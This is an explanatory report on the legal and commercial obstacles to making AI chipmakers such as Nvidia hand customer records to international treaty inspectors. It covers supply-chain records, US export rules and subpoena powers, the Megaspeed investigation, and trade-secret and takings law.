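# Legal and commercial obstacles to compelling chipmakers to share customer records with inspectors

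## What would inspectors ask a chipmaker for, and who holds it?

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Developers of the largest models need thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would restrain AI development by limiting, or at least monitoring, who holds these chips. No AI agreement with inspectors is in force, but under one, each member state would probably make a declaration, a formal statement of the chips it holds, makes or exports, which inspectors working for an international body or another state would check.

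The easiest way to cheat would be to leave some chips out of the declaration and keep them in an undeclared building. Inspectors who visit the declared data centres would then find the number of chips they expect. But the vendor (here, any company that sells AI chips or makes them for others) has its own count, which it needs for invoices, warranties and taxes.

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips of one model, but vendors' records show 130,000 delivered there. Inspectors could then ask about the other 30,000, using evidence that did not come from the state they are checking. The gap would not prove a violation, since some of those chips may have failed or been resold abroad. The records also would not show chips that were sold elsewhere and then smuggled in. The comparison is worth less when the vendor is a domestic company, because a government willing to falsify its declaration could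 also pressure its own chipmaker.

Getting a chipmaker's customer records is as much a legal problem as a technical one. Trade-secret law, confidentiality clauses, antitrust law, data-protection and secrecy laws, and limits on states' power over foreign companies may all obstruct inspectors. How much these obstacles matter depends on which records inspectors need and which companies have them.

### From the designer to the data centre

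The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, describe a supply chain concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia, based in California, designs the vast majority of AI chips but has no factories of its own. It relies on foundries, which manufacture chips to their customers' designs. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

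TSMC etches Nvidia's chips onto silicon wafers, many to a wafer. It can count the wafers and knows that the customer is Nvidia, but it has no need to know who will end up with the product. A packager then joins each processor to its memory and tests the result. Its records give a better count than TSMC's because they leave out the chips that failed, but they also list Nvidia as the customer. A server maker builds several of the finished modules into a machine, and it often knows the buyer because it has to deliver the machine. AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026) reports that when the United States tightened its export rules in November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Those partners had the servers and the delivery addresses.

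The server maker may sell to the data centre through a distributor, which buys in bulk and resells, or a system integrator, which assembles a whole installation. For a small order, the distributor may be the only vendor that has dealt with the buyer. The data centre's operator, the last party in the chain, knows exactly where the chips are but may want to hide them.

Nvidia has only partial knowledge of this chain. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, it separated direct customers, such as distributors, server makers and large cloud companies, from indirect customers, who buy its products through them. Cloud companies and AI developers appear in both groups, and government bodies appear in the indirect one. Nvidia estimates revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. The designer therefore has the best record of total sales,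 but companies further down the chain have better records of where the chips went. An inspector who wants both would have to approach several vendors, probably in several states.

Some chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, are never sold this way. The only outside count of these chips is in the records of the foundry and other suppliers.

### What is in a customer record

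A vendor's customer record shows who bought which chips, how many, when, and where the vendor sent the bill and the chips. Inspectors who only want to compare a national total with a declaration can do without much of it.

| Field | Needed for a national count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Yes | Models differ greatly in computing power |
| Quantity | Yes | It is the count itself |
| Date | Yes | It ties the delivery to the period of the declaration |
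| Shipping address | Country only | It shows which state received the chips |
| End user | No | It matters when inspectors want to find particular chips |
| Buyer | No, if each chip appears once | It helps to trace resales and remove double counting |
| Billing address | No | It shows where an invoice went |
| Price | No, if the quantity is known | It turns revenue into a rough number of chips |

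Inspectors can count chips without knowing the buyer's name or the price, the two fields a vendor would most like to keep to itself. But they have to avoid double counting. The same chip can appear in Nvidia's books as a sale to a server maker in Taiwan and in the server maker's books as a sale to a company in Malaysia, so anyone who adds the two sets of totals counts it twice. To avoid this, inspectors could take figures only from the last vendor before the data centre, or match the two entries by buyer or serial number. If a total doesn't agree with a declaration, they will also want names, because they can't tell which sites to visit from a gap of 30,000 chips in a country's total.

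A recent letter to Nvidia gives an idea of what investigators ask for when they want customers' names. In the letter, dated 2 December 2026, the ranking members of the Senate finance and banking committees asked for a list of all Nvidia's customers in Singapore, with a contact person and the revenue from each (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They also asked where the chips went, by product and country of final destination. Because they asked for the revenue from each customer and not the number of chips, they would need prices to work out how many chips each one bought.

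### One company's sales, by three different addresses

The same letter concerns a change in Nvidia's accounts that shows how much a country's share of sales depends on which address is used. In its annual report for fiscal 2025 (the year to 26 January 2025), Nvidia sorted revenue by customers' billing location. Singapore accounted for about $23.6 billion, or 18% of the total, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia said that customers centralise their invoicing in Singapore while the products almost always go elsewhere.

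The low figure has some outside support. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports a February 2025 statement by Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, that products physically delivered to the country brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Inspectors would make roughly this comparison between a vendor's figure and a government's. If they mistook the billing figure for a delivery figure, they would look in Singapore for a large number of chips that Nvidia says it sent to other countries.

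Nvidia then began sorting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. For the quarter to July 2025, it had reported $10.2 billion from Singapore, 22% of revenue, but the revenue table in its next quarterly report no longer listed the country (Rogelberg, 2026, *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*). Nvidia (2026) has since recalculated the July 2025 quarter on the new basis. Although the underlying sales were unchanged, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China now total $959 million, less than a tenth of the earlier figure for Singapore alone.

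Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the change on 3 December 2026. Huang replied that it helped shareholders understand where the chips were going, and said of Singapore's share, "It has never been 22 percent." According to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* (2026), he also agreed to give the banking committee an accounting of the chips sold or shipped to the region. The disagreement arose partly because 22% was a share of billing, while Huang was referring to deliveries. But the location of a customer's headquarters is no better a guide to deliveries than the billing location. John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, made that objection in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026), and Nvidia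 cautions in its own reports that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere.

Taiwan is the clearest case. Customers headquartered there, many of them presumably server makers, accounted for $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. In *Segment Information* (2026), a note to that year's accounts, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe, but it did not break down the rest. The estimate also covers only where the end customers are based, which is not necessarily where the chips are.

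Nvidia's table lists $7.9 billion in revenue for China in the quarter to July 2026, but the advanced H200 chips it shipped there under US licences brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Gaming products could explain part of the difference, as could server makers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong and customers elsewhere. People outside the company cannot tell from the table whether they do.

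The reports also omit customers' names. The fiscal 2025 annual report, as Quartz noted, listed the largest buyers as Direct Customers A, B and C, with 12%, 11% and 11% of revenue. The report for the quarter to July 2026 no longer uses letters and refers to "one direct customer" with 16% of revenue, or about $15 billion.

That report is still Nvidia's latest full quarterly filing, because the company missed the 4 December 2026 deadline for the next one. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, describes the reasons Nvidia gave. Senior managers had failed to report relationships as company policy required, and staff had not passed earlier reports on to the right people. Nvidia was also re-examining whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan had complied with US rules. Nvidia also said that PwC's audit of its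 internal controls no longer holds, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. Inspectors should therefore treat a vendor's books as a second count that needs checking, for instance against the records of the foundry and the server makers, although none of this shows that Nvidia miscounted its chips.

### What the proposals ask of vendors

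Published proposals rely heavily on vendors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. They write that a hidden data centre may be hard to detect and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, whereas few companies make the chips. In their scheme, inspectors first locate the chips, either through states' own reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories. They then monitor the chips with cameras or on-chip security features.

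*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips through supply-chain tracking and mandatory reporting, among other means, and track new ones from production onwards. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An order of that size would not show up in the published accounts of a company with $96 billion in quarterly revenue, so inspectors could not use those accounts to enforce the limit. They would need individual customer records, including those of distributors who handle small orders.

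*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of computing hardware, a chain of custody for chips, identity checks on buyers like those that banks carry out, and verification of the chips' location after the sale. Vendors would then have to collect information about end users that, as Nvidia's estimates suggest, they do not always have today. Vendors would also need to know who their buyers are under the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, which permits sales of AI chips to member states but not to outsiders.

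This literature discusses confidentiality mostly in connection with secrets other than customer records. Scher and colleagues list possible leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their agreement. In their executive summary, Scher and Thiergart describe ways to re-run a developer's computations or test its models without revealing them, and note that a location feature on the chip might disclose only the chip's general location. These protections cover what happens on the chips, not a vendor's list of customers and prices, which is partly the customers' secret.

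### Who asks, and what happens to the answer

The power to compel an answer also depends on who is asking. The vendor's home state, where the company has its headquarters or is incorporated, can usually back a demand with penalties. A foreign government may be unable to do so unless the company has a branch, staff or assets on that government's territory. An international body has only the powers that states have given it, and would normally have to work through a government. Scher and colleagues assign the task of locating chips to the member states' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies.

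Collecting a record from the vendor, passing it to another state or an international body, and checking it against a declaration are separate steps, and a law can permit one while forbidding the next. A government that obtains customer names for its own export controls may have no right to send them abroad. An international body that receives only national totals can compare them with a declaration, but it cannot tell whether the totals are accurate unless it is allowed to check a sample of the underlying invoices.

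Collection by the chipmaker's home state is the most practiced step. In May 2025, for example, US Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspected of violating export controls.

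## What can a chipmaker's own government already compel?

Nvidia is an American company, so the officials who wanted its records on Megaspeed could rely on American law. They began by asking for the records, but if Nvidia had refused, they would have had several ways to compel it. Most of these would work just as well on AMD, Google or any other chip designer based in the United States.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, but prosecutors and Congress have their own powers. The table is ordered from duties that bind a company without a request to letters it may lawfully ignore.

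| Power | Records it reaches | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Export record-keeping duty | Papers on exports and re-exports | Fine, and probably a subpoena |
| Licence condition | Whatever BIS makes a condition of the export | Fine or loss of the licence |
| BIS subpoena | Records relevant to an export inquiry | Court order, then contempt |
| Grand jury subpoena | Records relevant to a possible crime | Contempt |
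| Defense Production Act survey | Industry data, including domestic sales | Up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine, or both |
| Letter from members of Congress | Anything they choose to ask about | Nothing, unless a committee issues a subpoena |

### Records and licences

Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, requires companies to keep records of any transaction the regulations cover, including contracts, invoices, correspondence and account books. Companies must keep these records for five years after the export, or any later resale abroad that they know about.

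Under Part 762, BIS first asks the company for these records. If the company doesn't cooperate, BIS may issue a subpoena, and if the company ignores that, the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. Once BIS has made even an informal request, the company may not destroy the records without written permission. Breaking the regulations can bring a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction.

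These documents would supply most of a customer record, but only for transactions that the regulations cover. When Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Texas, for example, the sale is not an export, and export law gives BIS no general right to collect records of domestic sales. Inspectors would need those records to check a declaration by the United States.

Vendors need a licence for some exports. The application must include the purchaser, any intermediaries, the end user, the quantity and the price, so BIS has a nearly complete customer record before the chips leave. BIS can also attach conditions to the licence. In January 2026 it published terms in the Federal Register for certain chip exports to China. Under those terms, the recipient must screen remote users of the chips, and the vendor's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers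 in the United States for use there. A vendor has to reveal its American sales of that product to show that it has kept below the cap, so BIS gets domestic figures too, but only from companies that want the licence.

### Subpoenas, surveys and Congress

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can issue subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or testify. It does not need evidence of a violation to do so. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court required only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant.

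A federal grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, has even more latitude to demand records. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company that objects on grounds of relevance must show there is no reasonable possibility that the records will help the investigation. The company also can't invoke the right against self-incrimination, because corporations don't have it. But prosecutors may use a grand jury only to investigate possible crimes, so they could not use one to count chips for a treaty. Secrecy rules also limit who prosecutors can share the records with.

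The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, is better suited to counting. Section 705 allows the government to demand information for studies of the country's industrial base, and BIS carries out compulsory surveys under it. BIS could use such a survey to collect sales figures, including domestic sales, from every American vendor without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. In September 2024 it proposed using the Act to require quarterly reports from companies with very large computing clusters. It never adopted the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The Commerce Department has also requested data voluntarily, as in 2021, when it asked chip companies for supply-chain data. Under the renewal Congress passed in 2018, the survey power was set to expire on 30 September 2025. An inspection system built on it would depend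 on Congress repeatedly extending it.

Members of Congress can write to any company, but a letter has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, and defying one is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. A subpoena must have a legislative purpose, which is partly why congressional letters tend to mention laws the members are considering.

Congress can also get records from BIS. The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to give information it has collected to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or senior minority member asks for it. In July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power to require information from the administration about the enforcement of export controls on AI chips, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

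### The hotel-register case

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of business records as well as homes. The leading modern case on routine inspection of such records, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), concerned hotel guest registers.

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name and address, the vehicle, the room, the dates and the method of payment, and to keep the record for 90 days. Any police officer could demand to see it. A hotelier who refused committed a misdemeanour punishable by up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel owners sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. It held that the city could not punish hoteliers for refusing without first giving them a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker.

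The Court left in place the duty to keep the register. It also suggested an easy remedy: an officer could issue an administrative subpoena, without probable cause, and the hotelier could ask a judge to quash it. If the officer feared that the hotelier would alter the register, he could guard it until the judge decided. Under *Patel*, Congress could not make it a crime for Nvidia to turn away an inspector who arrived unannounced and demanded its sales ledger on the spot, but it could probably make Nvidia produce the ledger a few weeks later, after a hearing if the company wanted one.

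Under an exception for closely regulated industries, officials may inspect without a warrant or a hearing. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a vehicle scrapyard. AI chips resemble firearms in that the government restricts who may buy them on security grounds. However, it restricts exports far more than the design and sale of chips at home. The Court also refused to extend the exception to hotels, despite their long history of regulation. It would be risky to draft a treaty on the assumption that chipmakers qualify.

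Regular reports raise a slightly different problem because the company has to send in records about all its customers, even those no one has asked about. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions, partly because the required information was limited and related to a real investigative need. A federal judge in New York took a stricter view in *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) and blocked a city law that would have made home-rental websites hand over data on nearly all their hosts every month. Quarterly totals by chip model and country look more like the bank reports and would be harder to challenge in court than a monthly list of every customer with names and prices.

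Customers would be less likely than the vendor to succeed with a constitutional objection. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's own records, and a company that buys chips would probably be in the same position.

### What foundries report about their customers

BIS already requires chip manufacturers to report on their customers, although the rule covers few of the chips that matter most. It introduced the rule in January 2025, after learning that chips TSMC had made for a Chinese company, Sophgo, were really AI processors for Huawei, which is under US sanctions. A foundry often can't tell what a design is for, because a customer may understate a chip's performance or have another company package several modest chips into one powerful processor.

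BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager must presume that any logic chip made with a sufficiently advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip, which under the rules of January 2025 needed an export licence for any destination. It can overcome this presumption if a designer trusted by BIS vouches for the chip, or if the foundry or an approved packager attests that the finished chip has too few transistors to be restricted, generally fewer than 30 billion.

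BIS trusts two groups of chip designers. It has vetted the "approved" designers and lists them by name. The "authorized" designers are headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, have no parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (China included), and have agreed to supply the foundry with information for BIS.

Section 743.9 of the export regulations requires foundries to file quarterly reports, which cover only authorized designers. For each designer, the foundry gives a name, address and contact person, and the product names, model numbers and quantities of restricted chips sold in the quarter. It also attaches a vetting form, with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination. The first reports were due on 31 May 2025. BIS put the duty on foundries because very few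 companies can make these chips, while many design or package them.

If a Canadian start-up with authorized status orders 5,000 AI processors from TSMC, TSMC reports the start-up's name, the chip model and the quantity to BIS. If the start-up then sells all 5,000 to a data centre in another country, TSMC has nothing more to report, because its customer was the start-up. The reports therefore identify the foundry's customers, but not the end user or delivery address that inspectors would need to find the chips.

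TSMC would not have to report an Nvidia order for 500,000 processors under this section, because Nvidia was one of the 33 companies on the first approved list, along with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The exemption makes sense for a rule against disguised Chinese orders, since companies like Google are not suspected of being fronts for Huawei. But it exempts most of the world's AI chips, including the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves. BIS reserved the right to require reporting on approved designers that raise security concerns, so it would only have to widen an existing report to cover Nvidia.

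The reports are also likely to shrink, because a foundry stops reporting on a designer once BIS approves that designer. BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. Under the original rule, a designer that wanted to keep it after 13 April 2026 had to apply for approval, and would lose it 180 days after applying. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day could remain authorized until late June 2027.

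### Objections and doubts about enforcement

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, responded to BIS's request for comments on the 2025 rule. It made seven points about the foundry provisions, none of them about confidentiality or the quarterly reports. It wanted exemptions for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, for test chips, and for wafers that several customers share for prototypes. It also asked BIS to leave non-functional "dummy" transistors out of the count, extend approval to subsidiaries, and revise a definition. Finally, it complained that a packager could not accurately vouch for a finished chip before the foundry had sent it the silicon.

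The industry's main trade body objected to the rule's scope and workload, not to giving the government customers' names. This is only weak evidence that chipmakers would accept wider reporting. Most of the association's largest members were on the approved list, so their own orders would not appear in the reports. Individual companies may also have raised confidentiality in their own comments, parts of which BIS allowed them to keep out of the public file.

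It is less clear how firmly BIS has enforced the rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the administration to ask for enforcement. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that the administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the foundry rule, which left it unclear whether TSMC still had to carry out the checks. BIS says the announcement covered the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate measure that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. BIS's decision in April 2026 to extend the foundry rule's deadline supports its account, since it had little reason to extend a deadline in a rule it had abandoned. Even so, companies were left in doubt for more than a year about a duty that was formally in force.

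### New reports from exporters

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, gives the government more information about the other end of the supply chain. Vendors now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if certain reporting requirements are met. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting, which could be a server maker or a distributor as well as Nvidia.

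For these five countries, then, BIS should normally have a record of each lawful shipment, in either a licence application or an exporter's report. Adding up the two kinds of record would give BIS something close to the national count an inspector would want, although it would still miss smuggled chips.

Vendors must also find out more about what their customers do. Exporters now need a licence for any shipment, anywhere, that they know will go to a data centre supplying a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing capacity, or roughly 760 H100s. BIS expects data centres, foreign foundries and exporters to check who owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. A vendor that does so will hold better customer records than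 Nvidia appears from its accounts to have had until now, and BIS could demand those records too.

The same rule narrows the ways of overcoming the presumption for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Foundries will probably have to apply for more licences as a result, and BIS will learn about those orders from the applications. But BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced and which would have given it licence records or other paperwork for AI chip exports to most of the world. Shipments to many US allies still need no licence, and the new exporter reports do not cover them. The new rule is open for comment until January 2027, so the details could change.

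### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed investigation is a test of how the government uses these powers against a large customer of Nvidia, the country's most valuable chipmaker. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official history in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after spotting suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. The departments did not mention a subpoena in connection with the May 2025 request for Nvidia's records, or say what Nvidia supplied. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and carried out an end-use check, which is a visit to see whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as it said it would.

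Treaty inspectors would follow much the same sequence, starting with the vendor's records and then making a visit. The departments did not publish the results of either step. After the visit, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Press reports give a less flattering account of the handover. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times story that the Commerce inquiry stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which summarises the same reporting, unnamed officials said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and reportedly cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. Commerce says it acted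 "strictly by the book". The official dates are compatible with the press account, since the departments did not say exactly when the Justice Department took over. No public court filing settles why the Commerce inquiry ended.

The subpoenas are also known only from press reports so far. On 2 December 2026, *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) cited a source who said that the Justice Department had served Nvidia with subpoenas connected to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia was not the target. If the source is right, prosecutors were using compulsion, whether for the first time or again, about 18 months after Commerce's first request. As of 1 December, no charges in the Megaspeed case were public.

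On the day of that report, the senators asked Nvidia for a list of its Singapore customers. Their Senate Finance Committee letter also asked how much revenue came from Megaspeed, broken down by product, and set a deadline of 14 December. Citing press reports, the senators put Megaspeed's purchases between March 2024 and June 2025 at nearly $12 billion. They wrote as members of the minority, so Nvidia could have declined without legal consequences. But they also signed as incoming chairs, and from January 2027 they will be much better placed to obtain a committee subpoena.

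BIS already had the legal power to obtain the relevant records. Export rules required Nvidia to keep them, and BIS could have issued a subpoena at any time after May 2025. Under Part 762, BIS normally requests records before it subpoenas them, so starting with a request is not in itself a sign of reluctance. The Departments of Commerce and Justice also point to 17 defendants charged with chip smuggling in six investigations under the Trump administration, which suggests that officials are willing to act against smugglers. There is less evidence about how hard they will press a major vendor for its records. If the reports about Nvidia's lawyer are accurate, a senior official's permission was enough to slow an inquiry that the law fully supported.

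That discretion would affect inspectors most when they were checking America's own declaration. The US government wants to know how many chips reach Malaysia or China, and has built its reporting rules around that interest. It has much less reason to make Nvidia disclose how many go to Texas, and so far no standing rule requires vendors to report domestic shipments.

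## Does trade-secret law protect customer lists from inspectors?

Nvidia's list of customers, with what each one bought and paid, is almost certainly a trade secret. The company could sue a rival that stole the list, but it would have little ground to refuse a government that demanded it under a statute. It would have stronger grounds to object if the government then wanted to pass the list to inspectors from another state or an international body.

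### The test for a trade secret

Most countries apply nearly the same test for trade secrets because members of the World Trade Organization must follow its agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Article 39 requires them to protect information if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

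The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue in federal court, covers all kinds of business and financial information. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* sets much the same conditions. Dubey (2026), who compares the US and EU laws, describes the Directive as only a minimum standard, so a vendor may have stronger protection in one EU country than in another.

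A bare list of names might not qualify as a trade secret, because everyone in the industry knows that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon buy AI chips. In *American Paper & Packaging v. Kirgan* (1986), a California appeals court refused to protect a list of businesses whose need for packaging was obvious to any competitor. In *Morlife v. Perry* (1997), another California court protected a roofing company's list because the company had worked to find out which building owners wanted its service. A list of small chip buyers who deal with one distributor looks more like the roofing company's list.

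A customer list has a much stronger claim to trade-secret protection if it includes quantities and prices, since few people outside each deal know them and Nvidia does not even name its largest customers in its accounts. National totals are harder to claim as secrets, but if a country has only one large data centre, its total is in effect one customer's record. Data that do not qualify as trade secrets may still be confidential business information, a wider category that several American laws protect.

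### What others could learn from the list

Suppose a leaked list shows that a large cloud company paid $30,000 each for 100,000 chips, while a start-up paid $38,000 each for 2,000 of the same model. AMD would learn what price it had to beat to win over each customer. The start-up would learn that it had paid $16 million more than it would have at the cloud company's price, and would probably ask for a discount next time.

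Other cloud companies would see roughly how much computing power their competitor was about to add, and the delivery addresses would show them where. An AI developer could estimate when a rival would be able to train a larger model.

A share trader would want the customer list before Nvidia published its quarterly results. Early news that one of the largest customers had halved its orders could move the share prices of Nvidia and its suppliers.

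Congress has for decades taken seriously the harm competitors could do with a company's customer records. The U.S. Department of Justice's 1981 legal opinion *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* quotes a 1979 House debate on export records. Representative Dante Fascell said that customers' names and the prices of goods are, and should be, trade secrets. Another member warned that foreign competitors would gain most from publication, because they would not have to reveal the same information.

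The danger from share traders is more hypothetical for chips, but Congress has addressed a similar danger in farming. Under the *Trade Secrets Act*, a federal official who leaks business secrets faces up to a year in prison. An official who leaks unpublished crop information that could affect prices, or who speculates on it, faces up to ten years.

### Why a statute can override secrecy

Trade-secret laws mainly forbid obtaining secrets improperly or betraying a confidence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but excludes any lawful way of acquiring the information. The Act also exempts the lawful activities of federal, state and local government. BIS would not violate it by subpoenaing Nvidia's customer list, and Nvidia would not violate it by complying.

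The exemption does not mention foreign governments or international bodies. An inspector who lawfully received the customer list from BIS would not have used improper means. But an inspector who worked for a foreign government and persuaded an Nvidia employee to copy the list could be prosecuted for economic espionage.

European law is more explicit. Article 1(2) of the Directive leaves intact any rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities "for the performance of the duties of those authorities". Article 3(2) makes disclosure lawful whenever it is "required or allowed by Union or national law". According to the European Parliament's summary, the Directive also does not affect rules under which authorities later publish what they have collected.

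These exceptions depend on European or national legislation. A treaty that a member state had signed but not yet written into its law might not be enough, and an order from the US government would not be. The Directive also does not release officials from their own duties of confidentiality.

TRIPS is no obstacle either. Article 39 is aimed at dishonest commercial practices, and its special rule on data that companies submit to governments covers only test data for medicines and farm chemicals.

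### When disclosure becomes a taking

An American vendor could still seek compensation. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The law allowed EPA to use the data when it judged competitors' applications and to release much of it to the public. Congress had changed the rules twice, so whether this was a taking of Monsanto's property depended on when the company had submitted the data.

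| Date of submission | What the pesticide law provided | Would use or release be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about this kind of data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA had to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise and Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could use and release much of the data on stated terms | No |

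The Court asked whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation, backed by its investment, that EPA would keep the data secret. Monsanto had that expectation for data it submitted from 1972 to 1978, because the government had explicitly promised secrecy. It had no such expectation for later data, because it knew the new terms and submitted the data anyway in exchange for the right to sell its products.

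The earliest data were the hardest part of the case. The Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for officials to disclose such data without authority, but the Court held that the Act did not guarantee companies confidentiality. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed because she could not see why a criminal law should create a weaker expectation of secrecy than the 1972 clause, which penalized officials only if they intended to defraud.

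Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could not prevent it. The Court threw out an order that had stopped EPA from applying the law, because the company could sue for compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act, which allows claims for money against the federal government. A similar claim by Nvidia would make sharing its records with inspectors more expensive for the government, but would probably not stop it.

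The government can reduce that expense by announcing its terms before it collects the records. Congress did something like this when it narrowed the confidentiality of export records in 1979. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the change applied only to information collected after 30 June 1980, which gave exporters almost a year to prepare. Under a chip agreement, inspectors would also want old sales records, to count chips already in use. BIS could ask vendors for those records again under new terms, but the vendors would object that they had made the sales under the old terms.

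Chipmakers would also object that they get nothing in return for reporting domestic sales. Monsanto gave up its data for a licence to sell a dangerous product, and an exporter of advanced chips is in a similar position, but a company needs no licence to sell chips to a data centre in Texas. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that allowed the state to publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette.

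The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) is more favourable to governments. Oregon makes drug companies explain certain price rises, and the state can publish what they mark as trade secrets if the public interest requires it. It had never done so, although companies had filed thousands of claimed secrets. The appeals court refused to hold that every such publication would be a taking, partly because drugmakers work in a heavily regulated industry and should expect such rules. Judge Bea, who thought part of the law violated free speech, agreed with the result on takings, according to the Ninth Circuit's summary. A company could still bring a takings claim over a particular release.

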